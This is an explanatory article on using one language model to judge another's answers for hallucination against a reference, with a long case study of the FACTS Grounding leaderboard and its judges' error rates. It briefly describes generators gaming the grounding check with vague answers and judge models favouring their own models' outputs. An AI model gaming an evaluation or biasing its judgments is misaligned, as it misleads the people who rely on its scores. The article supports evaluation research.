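# Using one language model to check another for hallucination against a reference

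## How one model checks another against a reference

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent statements that have no basis in the documents they were supposed to use. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. A common way to catch them is to give a second language model the answer and some trusted material, and have it check whether the material supports the answer. The model that writes the answer is the generator, the model that checks it is the judge, and the trusted material is the reference. In this setting, a hallucination is a claim that the reference contradicts or does not support. The word can also describe other failures, such as answers that ignore the user's instructions.

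The method took shape in 2023. In March, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, had ChatGPT compare summaries with their source articles. In May, Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, gave language models the same instructions as human raters, and the models favoured the same texts as the experts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced claim-by-claim scoring in *FActScore*. They split machine-written biographies into short facts and measured the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT's biographies. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version. In June, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the idea "LLM-as-a-judge" and published the first systematic study of it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot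 Arena*.

### The steps of the loop

First, the generator answers a question. In many products, software has already searched a collection of documents and pasted the passages it found into the generator's prompt, and the same passages later serve as the reference. Next, a program splits the answer into claims, usually by calling a language model. Each claim is a single statement that a reader could check. The judge then reads a prompt that contains its instructions, the question, the answer and a reference section, which holds the reference. It returns a verdict on each claim or on the whole answer, often with an explanation. A researcher may record the verdict as a test score, while a company may withhold the answer, send it back to the generator for revision, or use the verdict to train the generator.

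Real judges differ in how many of these steps they carry out. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) uses a very short prompt. The judge reads the question, the evidence and the answer, then replies with one word, True for hallucinated or False for supported, without splitting the answer into claims or explaining its verdict. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), the judge also assesses the whole answer at once, but must reason step by step before giving its verdict. The judge in *WinSyn* (2026) carries out most of the steps in a single call. It breaks the answer into claims, searches the retrieved passages for each one, and fills in a form with the claim, a label, the identifier of the supporting passage and a brief reason. Stricter formats require the judge to copy out an excerpt from the reference as evidence.

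The order of explanation and verdict matters because a language model writes from left to right, with each word depending on the words before it. An explanation that comes after the verdict therefore cannot have shaped it. Luo and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often gave its conclusion first and its reasoning afterwards, even when the prompt told it to reason step by step and then answer. Such an explanation may still be correct, but it justifies a verdict the model has already given.

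### A source document or a known correct answer

The reference can be a source document, such as a policy page, a news article or a set of search results, in which case the judge checks whether the document establishes each claim in the answer. It can also be a correct answer that somebody has already written down, and the judge then checks whether the two answers have the same meaning, even if the wording differs.

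*Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026) uses two separate prompts to judge answers from a question-answering system for Nepali law. In one, the judge compares the answer with the correct one and returns 1 or 0. In the other, it checks that the retrieved passages fully support every claim. The two checks can give different results. When the system replies that the passages contain no basis for an answer, the comparison prompt requires a 0, although the reply makes no legal claim that a passage could contradict.

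Known correct answers are available only for questions that somebody has already answered, so they suit tests and exams. A live product has to check claims against documents that it already has or finds during the check. The judge pipeline in *HalluHard* (2026), for example, runs a web search for each claim and checks the claim against the results.

Either kind of reference gives the judge something more reliable than its own answer to check against. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of a reference on ten maths questions, running each twice with the order of the answers swapped. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 6 when the prompt had it reason step by step, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. The drop from 70% to 15% is large, though it comes from only 20 trials per prompt. GPT-4 could solve such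 problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in its prompt had misled it.

### Grounded is different from true

An answer is grounded if the reference supports all its factual claims, whether or not those claims are true. Min and colleagues built this into their definition because they think whether a statement counts as true should depend on a source that readers trust. *WinSyn*'s instructions likewise define faithfulness as "grounding in retrieved evidence, not factual correctness".

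An answer that repeats a shop's out-of-date policy page is grounded but false. A true claim is still unsupported if the reference does not contain it, so the correct label can depend on which reference is chosen. One of the biographies in the *FActScore* study included the claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper confirms this, but its page on Arbore does not mention it, and the human checkers marked the claim as not supported. That label would be right if the reference were only Arbore's page, but Min and colleagues counted the label as a mistake because their reference was the whole of Wikipedia.

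An answer can also be correct on the main point but include ungrounded details. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) measured correctness and groundedness separately for systems that answer questions from records of long conversations. The judge saw the source evidence but not the known correct answers. Some systems added explanation to their answers, and it often contained wrong dates, wrong names or unsupported details.

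A generator can add such things even when the right document is in its prompt, partly because it also has stored knowledge from training. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out that models can ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned, so putting the right information in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will use it.

Most prompts relax the strict rule in some way. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, the judge may accept whatever follows directly from the article. *WinSyn* goes further and has the judge mark common knowledge and trivially true statements as supported even if no passage contains them. An answer is then not flagged for mentioning that Paris is in France, but the judge has to use its own stored knowledge to decide what counts as common. Two judges can therefore follow their instructions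 and still give opposite verdicts on the same sentence, and hallucination rates from different prompts are hard to compare.

### A worked example

Suppose a shop's returns policy contains only two rules, that items can be returned within 30 days and that refunds go to the original card. A customer asks how returns work, and the shop's assistant makes three claims in reply: items can be returned within 60 days, the refund goes to the original card, and return shipping is free.

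| Claim in the answer | What the policy contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Returns are possible within 60 days | A limit of 30 days | Contradicted |
| Refunds go to the original card | The same rule | Supported |
| Return shipping is free | Nothing about shipping costs | Unsupported |

The usual score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{1}{3} \approx 33\%$$

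A judge that returns a single verdict on the whole answer would simply flag it, because one bad claim is enough.

The two failed claims need different repairs, which the score does not show. The 60-day claim contradicts the policy and can be fixed by writing 30. The free shipping claim is unsupported but may be true; perhaps another page on the shop's site promises it. The repair is to find that page or drop the claim. Many judges do not distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones. *WinSyn*, for example, labels claims as supported, partially supported (worth half a point) or unsupported, but has no label for contradiction.

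The score also treats all claims as equally important, which Min and colleagues state as an assumption. But the claim about the deadline matters more than the others to a customer who sends a parcel back on day 45. The formula doesn't penalise omissions either. If the assistant had replied only that refunds go to the original card, it would have scored 100% despite leaving out the deadline. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average number of facts per answer, and how often the generator declines to answer, next to the score.

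### Splitting an answer into claims

Splitting a sentence into separate facts lets the checker judge each one individually. Min and colleagues found an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A single verdict on such a sentence would either reject the supported facts or accept the unsupported ones.

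Language models are good at splitting an answer into separate claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors manually checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from. Another 13, about 3%, matched the answer but made no sense without the surrounding text.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose three tests for good claims. The claims must follow from the answer, they must cover everything in it that a reader could check, and each must keep the context it needs. Their example for the last test is a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which a guest called John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker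 might find Smith opposing regulation in health care and call the claim false, even though the original sentence was accurate. They conclude that missing context matters only if restoring it would change the verdict. Their tool, Claimify, also drops a sentence if its meaning is still ambiguous after a look at the question and the nearby text. That avoids checking a claim the generator never made, but it leaves the sentence unchecked.

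Unlike others, they don't test whether a claim is as small as possible, because splitting has no clear stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" makes two claims, but a splitter could also extract "California exists". In the returns example, a splitter that also listed "the shop accepts returns" and "the shop gives refunds" would add two supported claims and raise the score from 1/3 to 3/5 without any change to the answer. Scores are therefore comparable only when the same splitter produced them.

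Large claims are hard to score when only part of the claim is wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France, as of 2026, has 64.5 million people excluding its overseas departments. Checked as one claim, this fails entirely if only the year is wrong, but splitting it into small pieces separates the population figure from the date and exclusion needed to check it. The paper's method keeps the core statement and its qualifiers together for checking but scores each separately, so a wrong year makes only one of the three parts wrong. On 157 biographies, with the largest of the paper's Qwen models, the method's scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 9.0 for a method that keeps each claim whole.

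Splitting can even make verdicts worse. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested it on rumours from Twitter, with news articles as evidence. Checking each rumour whole gave a score of 0.56 (on macro-F1, a measure explained below). Splitting raised the score to 0.63 when every piece came with its own hand-picked evidence and a correct human label, but without the labels it fell from 0.63 to 0.55. When the full evidence was repeated after each piece, the score was 0.59, close enough to 0.56 that chance could explain the gap. On a second dataset, splitting with repeated evidence and no labels lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69. Matching each claim to the right lines of a long reference is difficult. This difficulty can cancel the benefit of splitting when the reference is a stack of news reports, though it hardly arises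 with a two-rule returns policy.

### Measuring how often a judge is wrong

A judge's miss rate is the share of hallucinated answers that it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of grounded answers that it flags. Many papers use sensitivity and specificity instead, but the meanings of those terms, unlike miss rate and false-alarm rate, depend on which outcome the researchers call positive. Luo and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of inconsistent summaries that the judge flags, so it equals one minus the miss rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of correct answers that the judge passes, so it equals one minus the false-alarm rate.

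How far a user can trust a flag depends on its precision, the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated. Precision depends on how common hallucinations are, as well as on the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, a judge with a 20% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 40 of the 50 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 grounded answers, so 40 of its 135 flags are correct, a precision of about 30%.

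| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Grounded | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 40 are right:

$$\text{precision of a flag} = \frac{40}{40 + 95} \approx 30\%$$

So seven in ten flagged answers are good, even though the judge's error rates look respectable. Only 10 of the 865 passed answers are hallucinated, about 1.2%, compared with 5% before the check.

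The share of hallucinated answers varies widely in practice. In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), small models hallucinated on 93% of one set of questions and about 2.5% of another. The judge in the example would be right in 99% of its flags on the first set and 17% on the second.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when one class is rare. The example judge gets 895 of 1,000 verdicts right, or 89.5%. A judge that passed everything without reading it would get 95%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of hallucinated answers caught and the share of grounded answers passed:

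$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1 - \text{miss rate}) + (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}{2} = \frac{0.80 + 0.90}{2} = 85\%$$

The judge that passes everything scores 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Macro-F1, the other common summary, is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. For hallucinated answers, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flags that are right and recall R is the share of hallucinated answers caught. In the example, F1 is 0.43 for hallucinated answers and 0.94 for grounded ones, so macro-F1 is 0.69. If half of the 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the same judge's macro-F1 would be 0.85. Balanced accuracy is 85% in both cases because it does not depend on the share of answers that are hallucinated.

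A single score can hide a large gap between how well a model recognises consistent summaries and how well it catches inconsistent ones. Luo and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages the two rates, because their six test sets were uneven; in one, the smaller class made up only 6.6% of the summaries. Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step raised its balanced accuracy on five of the six sets, by between 1.7 and 11 percentage points, and brought the scores to between 61% and 83%. The scores hid a strong bias towards passing summaries. On five sets, ChatGPT passed more than 95% of the consistent summaries. Given its balanced accuracy, it must also have passed at least 28% of the inconsistent ones on the best of those five sets and more than 70% on the worst. In one case, the article reported that people on welfare payments made up half of a rental company's income. The summary dropped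 the words "half of", and ChatGPT passed it. Luo and colleagues suspect that it relied on similar wording, which such a small change barely affects.

Min and colleagues saw the same leaning in ChatGPT when it judged single facts. Most of its errors were unsupported facts that it labelled supported. Their automatic scorer is known for an error rate under 2%, but that is the gap between the scorer's average and the human average. Misses and false alarms can cancel out in an average, so a small gap is little evidence that any one verdict is right.

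The share of answers that a judge flags is not the hallucination rate either. In the example the judge flags 13.5% of the answers when 5% are hallucinated. If both error rates are known, an old formula from medical testing, which Lee and colleagues adapt to language models, recovers the true share:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.135 - 0.10}{0.70} = 5\%$$

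The judge's error rates have to be measured on answers that people have labelled. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the judge has a 30% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, it takes about 200 labelled answers to narrow the true share to a range of ten percentage points. The correction also assumes that the judge errs as often in use as it did on the labelled set, which is doubtful if the labelled mistakes are cruder than those users meet.

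*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on judges that monitored automated transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one setting the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can correct for that. When a dashboard shows no hallucinations, the generator may be very good or the judge may be missing nearly everything, and the only way to tell is to have people check a sample.

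## FACTS Grounding: a panel of judges scores long answers

FACTS Grounding is a public test of whether language models can write long answers based only on a document in their prompt. Google DeepMind launched it in December 2024 with a leaderboard on Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform. A panel of language models judges the answers. The papers behind the test compare these judgments with human labels in enough detail to calculate the judges' miss rates and false-alarm rates.

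The test has 1,719 examples, according to *FACTS Grounding* (2024), Google DeepMind's post announcing it. Each example combines a document, an instruction to use only that document, and a user's request. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read), or about 20,000 words, but the average is 2,500 tokens. About half of the documents are medical or legal. In one example, the document describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows, and the user asks how such robots work and how they will affect the people who do the job now.

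For *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had outside workers write the requests, then checked every example by hand. They left out creative writing, mathematics and tasks that needed expert knowledge, so most requests involve finding facts or summarising them. The documents came from the web, and the models may have read some of them in training. Jacovi and colleagues think this matters little, because the requests are new and the score rewards keeping to the document even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. They also keep 859 examples private so that nobody can train on them.

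### One ungrounded claim fails the answer

An answer passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support, so the shop assistant's reply about returns would fail. Greetings, opinions and disclaimers need no support.

The rule makes sense for readers who may act on any sentence of an answer. It also makes long answers riskier than short ones, and it magnifies the judge's own mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of grounded sentences, each independently of the others. On an answer of 20 grounded sentences, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is

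$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

so a judge that is right about 98% of grounded sentences would fail a third of these answers.

The same errors make the miss rate look lower than it is. If one of the 20 sentences is hallucinated and the judge accepts it, the judge still has a 32% chance of wrongly rejecting at least one of the other 19. The answer then fails, as it should, but for the wrong reason, and scoring against whole-answer labels counts this as a success.

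### Seven prompts for the same verdict

The first version of the test used three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts on each judge and compared the verdicts with human labels on 402 answers, 87% of them grounded. In their results, "positive" means grounded, so their false-positive rate ("FPR") is the miss rate and their false-negative rate ("FNR") is the false-alarm rate.

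The simplest prompt asks for one verdict on the whole answer. The judge is given the request, the document and the answer, and must reply "Accurate" or "Inaccurate" after thinking step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4o judged 93.55% of the hallucinated answers accurate.

Another prompt has the judge fill in four named fields in JSON for every sentence: the sentence itself, a label, a short rationale and an excerpt from the document. The label can be supported, unsupported or contradictory, and a fourth label covers sentences that need no support. The prompt includes an example in which the document says only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Apples are red" is supported, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support. The judge must be "very strict" and treat a sentence as unsupported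 unless it can find indisputable evidence. GPT-4o's miss rate with this prompt was 32.26%.

| Prompt given to GPT-4o | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole answer | 93.55% | 1.16% | 52.6% |
| Label each sentence, then give one verdict | 87.10% | 3.20% | 54.9% |
| Separate call for each part of the answer | 64.52% | 10.17% | 62.7% |
| JSON form, looser wording | 53.23% | 11.63% | 67.6% |
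| JSON form, strict wording | 32.26% | 17.15% | 75.3% |
| Strict JSON form with a double-check | 17.74% | 39.24% | 71.5% |

These rates fit 62 hallucinated and 344 grounded answers, a total of 406 rather than the stated 402. A judge that approved every answer would be right 84.73% of the time, the same accuracy GPT-4o had with the whole-answer prompt. With the strict JSON prompt, GPT-4o caught 42 of the 62 hallucinated answers instead of 4, but its accuracy fell to 80.54%.

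It is less clear which part of the form made the difference. The rationale and excerpt are very unlikely to have affected the label of their own sentence, because the form puts the label first. Labelling each sentence separately doesn't explain much of the difference either, at least for GPT-4o, which still missed 87% of hallucinations when it did this without the form. Strict wording probably helped. With the looser form, the judge isn't told to be strict and has to give a near-miss excerpt even when a sentence is unsupported. All three judges missed fewer hallucinations with the strict form but raised more false alarms. However, the strict form also adds a worked example of an unsupported sentence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

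The double-check takes each sentence and its excerpt from the form and asks the judge, in a fresh prompt, to answer yes or no to whether the excerpt establishes the sentence. For GPT-4o, this caught 9 more hallucinated answers but wrongly failed 76 more grounded ones. Of its 186 flags, 51 were right. This is probably partly because the second prompt contains the excerpt but not the document. A sentence that sums up three paragraphs can be grounded in the document and still fail when checked against the one line the judge copied out. The other two judges also missed fewer hallucinated answers, but their false alarms rose steeply.

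No single prompt was best for every model. Claude made more errors of both kinds with the strict form than with a separate call for each part of the answer. With separate calls, it missed 21% of hallucinated answers and flagged 22% of grounded ones, a balanced accuracy of 78%, the highest of all 21 combinations of judge and prompt. But Jacovi and colleagues selected prompts by macro-F1, which for Claude slightly favoured the prompt that labels each sentence and then gives one verdict. With that prompt, Claude flagged only 11% of grounded answers but missed 45% of hallucinated ones. They chose the strict JSON form for GPT-4o and Gemini. Gemini missed 56% of hallucinated answers with it and flagged 5% of grounded ones.

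The choice of measure more than doubled Claude's miss rate. Whether it was a bad choice depends on how the verdicts are used. A hospital that screens answers before patients read them would want the lower miss rate. For a leaderboard, treating all models alike matters more. Separate calls for each part of an answer also cost more.

*MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a hallucination test for models that listen to audio, improved its groundedness judge in stages and measured agreement with people after each one. The largest gain came from adding a rubric for each question that defined what counted as supported. Examples labelled by people and a refined prompt also helped, while web search changed little. The finished judge agreed with people 4.2 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. Agreement between people is a useful yardstick for any judge, since human labels contain errors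 too.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

The three judge models were also among the models being scored. Jacovi and colleagues found that models generally rated their own answers higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average. This self-preference may arise because judges favor familiar phrasing, or because a judge shares the misunderstandings of the generator it is checking and so misses the errors they cause.

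Self-preference is hard to see in the raw scores because the judges differ in strictness. On the public requests, GPT-4o passed 71.7% of its own answers, while Claude passed 79.2% of them and Gemini 86.7%. GPT-4o was the harshest judge of its own work, but it was even harsher towards most of the other models. Comparing how each judge ranks its own model is a fairer test. On the public requests, Claude ranked itself first of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. On the private requests, Claude also ranked itself fourth. An effect of about three points is close to the margin of error on each half of the test, so a single ranking is weak evidence about self-preference.

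FACTS Grounding averages scores across the panel to reduce the effect of each judge's bias toward its own model. Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of the model's answers that the judge passes, and the model's factuality score is the average of these percentages. The judges do not vote on individual answers. If every judge scores its own model about three points too high, averaging over three judges leaves each of those models with a bonus of about one point. All nine models on the first leaderboard came from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which each had one judge on the panel, so the bonuses roughly cancelled out between companies.

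In December 2025, the panel shrank to one Google model and one OpenAI model. A bonus of the same size would now add about a point and a half to the score of each judge's own model, and nothing to the scores of models from Anthropic or from xAI, the maker of Grok. This could change the order of closely ranked models, though most gaps on the leaderboard are larger. Averaging the judges' scores does not correct for hallucinations that every judge misses.

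### Vague answers that evade the check

A generator can avoid ungrounded claims by claiming very little. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The document explains why, but the generator answers, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This answer is grounded but tells the user nothing new.

The three judge models also check whether each answer is eligible, meaning that it deals with the request at all. Each judge lists the instructions in the request, ranks them by importance, compares the answer with a baseline answer, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. If all three report major issues, the answer is ineligible and counts as a failure, however well grounded it is.

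The eligibility check is lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 labelled answers, and the rates they report are consistent with 150 ineligible and 300 eligible answers. With the prompts they chose, Claude missed 63% of the ineligible answers, Gemini 74% and GPT-4o 81%. Since all three judges must agree to disqualify an answer, the panel would have caught at most the 19% of ineligible answers that GPT-4o caught. These figures assume that "positive" means ineligible. If it meant eligible, the three judges would have agreed on disqualifying at least 17% of the eligible answers, far more than they disqualified on the leaderboard.

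Jacovi and colleagues chose unanimity to remove the worst answers while keeping the focus on grounding. On the leaderboard, the check lowered the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. The check probably deters answers as empty as the one about revenue, but a generator could still gain by being somewhat vague and leaving out its lowest-confidence figures.

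### New judges in December 2025

A year after the launch, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) made the grounding test one of four in a larger suite. The others test recall of stored knowledge, web search and answering questions about images. The grounding requests stayed the same, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the three old judges, and the prompt changed slightly.

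Cheng and colleagues tested the candidates on 320 labelled answers. They report accuracy, precision and recall but not miss rates, which have to be calculated from the other figures. Precision here is the share of passed answers that are grounded, and recall is the share of grounded answers that pass. Gemini 1.5 Pro with the old prompt had an accuracy of 80.94%, a precision of 81.11% and a recall of 98.81%.

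An accuracy of 80.94% on 320 answers means 61 wrong verdicts. Let *G* be the number of grounded answers. The judge passes 0.9881*G* of them and wrongly flags the other 0.0119*G*. Dividing the grounded passes by the precision gives all the passes, and the difference between the two is the number of hallucinated answers that got through:

$$\frac{0.9881\,G}{0.8111} - 0.9881\,G \approx 0.2301\,G$$

The false alarms and the misses together make up the 61 errors:

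$$0.0119\,G + 0.2301\,G = 61 \quad\Rightarrow\quad G \approx 252$$

So 252 answers were grounded and 68 were not. (Cheng and colleagues print the split as 79:19, presumably a slip for 79:21.) The judge passed 0.2301 × 252, or 58, of the 68 hallucinated answers:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{58}{68} \approx 85\%$$

It wrongly flagged 3 of the 252 grounded answers, about 1%. The same steps give whole numbers for the other judges, which is a good sign that the split is right.

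| Judge | Accuracy | Hallucinated answers passed (of 68) | Grounded answers flagged (of 252) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 80.94% | 58 (85%) | 3 (1%) | 57% |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 79.06% | 49 (72%) | 18 (7%) | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 75.94% | 35 (51%) | 42 (17%) | 66% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 71.56% | 22 (32%) | 69 (27%) | 70% |
| Approving everything | 78.75% | 68 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 50% |

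Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of all the candidates but was nearly useless as a detector. Cheng and colleagues again selected judges by macro-F1, choosing GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the new prompt. Both were less accurate than a judge that approved every answer would have been, but they were still the better choice, because such a judge would give every generator the same score. Their macro-F1 scores were 65.3 and 65.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt scored 64.9, too small a difference to mean much on 320 answers.

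With the new prompt, GPT-5's miss rate fell from 72% to 32%, but its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 27%. The strict form had produced much the same trade-off in GPT-4o. Only 46 of GPT-5's 115 flags were right. The 32% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on 68 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 44%.

The old judges had much higher miss rates on the new test set than on the old one. GPT-4o's rose from 32% to 71%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 45% to 72% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 56% to 85%. The prompts may not match exactly, because Cheng and colleagues refer to a single old prompt, while the first version used two. The answers also differed, and perhaps newer generators make subtler mistakes, though the published figures don't settle this. The miss rates on the first set of answers were a poor guide to those on the next.

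### The standings

Kaggle now runs the tests and holds the private examples, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). In December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding test with 74.2%. The two models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third with 69.9% and 69.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, which led the suite as a whole, was fourth in grounding with 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, and OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4 mini scored 36.2% and 29.3%. By 25 March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*.

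LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists much higher scores of 87.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These appear to come from the old judges. The requests are the same in both versions, so the change of judges lowered one model's score by about 14 points and the other's by about 15, though the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro may differ from the later release. Comparing an old score with a new one would wrongly suggest that Google's models had become much worse at keeping to a document.

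### What a score means when the judges err this often

Lee and colleagues' correction for a judge's errors applies here too, so a score of 76% does not mean a hallucination in every fourth answer. On the 320 labelled answers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together had an average miss rate of 42% and an average false-alarm rate of 22%. If *g* is the true share of grounded answers, and if the judges err at those rates, the expected score before any disqualifications is

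$$\text{score} = (1 - 0.22)\,g + 0.42\,(1 - g) = 0.42 + 0.36\,g$$

A generator that never hallucinated would score 78%, and one that hallucinated in every answer would score 42%. GPT-5.2's 76% is therefore close to perfect on this scale, and most of its failures would be false alarms.

By the same formula, every ten points of real difference between two generators appear as 3.6 points on the leaderboard. The judges' errors shrink the differences but don't change the ranking, provided that the error rates are the same for every generator. Averaging over many answers also reduces chance errors. With 1,719 requests, most scores have a margin of about two points either way, so the leaderboard can separate two models if their true shares of grounded answers differ by more than about eight points. A verdict on a single answer is much less reliable, since more than half of each judge's flags in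 the labelled test were wrong.

Other comparisons also show that judges match people more closely on average scores than on individual verdicts. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about a deferral policy. People and a GPT-5.4 judge scored its answers for groundedness from 0 to 2, and their averages were almost identical, at 1.63 and 1.67. They agreed much less on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Many of the judge's errors must have cancelled out, with some scores too high and others too low. This did not happen when the same judge scored correctness. It averaged 1.44 against the people's 1.24, and kappa was only 0.14.

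A judge's bias does less harm if it is the same for every model. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of how well models recall little-known information, a GPT-5.6 Sol judge agreed with people on 90% to 93% of the answers from four models. It scored all four slightly too high, by 0.9 to 2.0 points, but ranked them in the same order as people did. It overscored GPT-5.6 Sol's own answers the most. The difference from the other models averaged less than a point, so it may well be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect from self-preference.

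The FACTS leaderboard casts doubt on the assumption of equal error rates. By the formula, no generator should score below 42%, yet o3 scored 36.2% and o4 mini 29.3%. Chance in a sample of 68 could lower the floor, but those two models would then have to hallucinate in the great majority of their answers. Disqualified answers could explain part of the gap, though under the old panel they never lowered a model's score by more than three points on average. More likely, the error rates vary between generators. The judges may catch o3's mistakes more easily than those in the labelled set, or they may wrongly flag something in the way it writes. These two explanations have opposite implications for how good o3 is. To tell them apart, people would have to label a sample of o3's own answers, and they would have to do the same for any other model whose score they want to read as a hallucination rate.

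## Making the judge quote the reference: MLflow, REC and Proof-Before-Preference

A verdict is easier to check if the judge quotes the passage that supports it. Someone reviewing flagged answers can then read one line instead of a 20,000-word document. Many judging tools now require such excerpts, as FACTS Grounding does in its strict JSON form. But a judge can quote a real sentence and still be wrong about the answer, or reach the right verdict without having used the sentence it quoted.

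### Four tests of an explanation

| Test | What it checks | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The excerpt appears word for word in the reference section | A program |
| Relevance | The excerpt is the passage that deals with the claim | A model or a person |
| Sufficiency | The excerpt establishes the verdict | A model or a person |
| Influence | The excerpt affected the verdict | An experiment |

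In the returns example, suppose the policy reads "You can return items within 30 days. Refunds go to the original card", and the judge correctly labels the 60-day claim contradicted. If the judge quotes "We accept returns for up to 30 days", the excerpt fails the existence test because the policy contains no such sentence. "Refunds go to the original card" exists but is irrelevant to the deadline. "You can return items" comes from the right sentence but is insufficient because it stops before the number. The full first sentence passes all three tests, but it may still not have influenced the label. The judge may have learned in training that shops usually allow 30 days, rejected the claim for that reason, and then found a line to quote.

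A program can run the existence test by comparing strings, once somebody has decided which differences to tolerate. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered 222 clinical questions and supported each claim with an excerpt from medical guidelines. These models were generators, but a judge has to copy text in the same way. The checking program accepted small differences in case, symbols and formatting, as well as an ellipsis in the middle of an excerpt. Allowing an ellipsis carries some risk, because the omitted text could include a "not". Essentially all of Claude Opus 5's 1,065 excerpts passed, compared with 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 66% of GPT-4.1 mini's. The check is therefore most useful for small, cheap models, which are also the most tempting to run on every answer a product gives.

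Relevance takes more judgement. A checking prompt in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) has a model reject a legal citation if the cited page discusses the same area of law but doesn't support the specific claim. The prompt also has the model check that any quoted words appear on the page, which a program could do more reliably and with almost no compute.

An excerpt can be genuine and still not fully support the claim it is attached to. In the clinical study, Claude Opus 5 attached at least one genuine excerpt to 98.0% of its claims, but its excerpts fully supported only 37.1% of them. For example, one claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the excerpt gave the dose and not the week. Zhang and colleagues then had a model search the guideline sections that Opus had read for better excerpts, and the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most of the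 claims were therefore grounded, but the original excerpts were too short or too few to show it. A reviewer who saw only those excerpts would have wrongly doubted almost half of the claims. The double-check in FACTS Grounding probably produced many of its false alarms in the same way.

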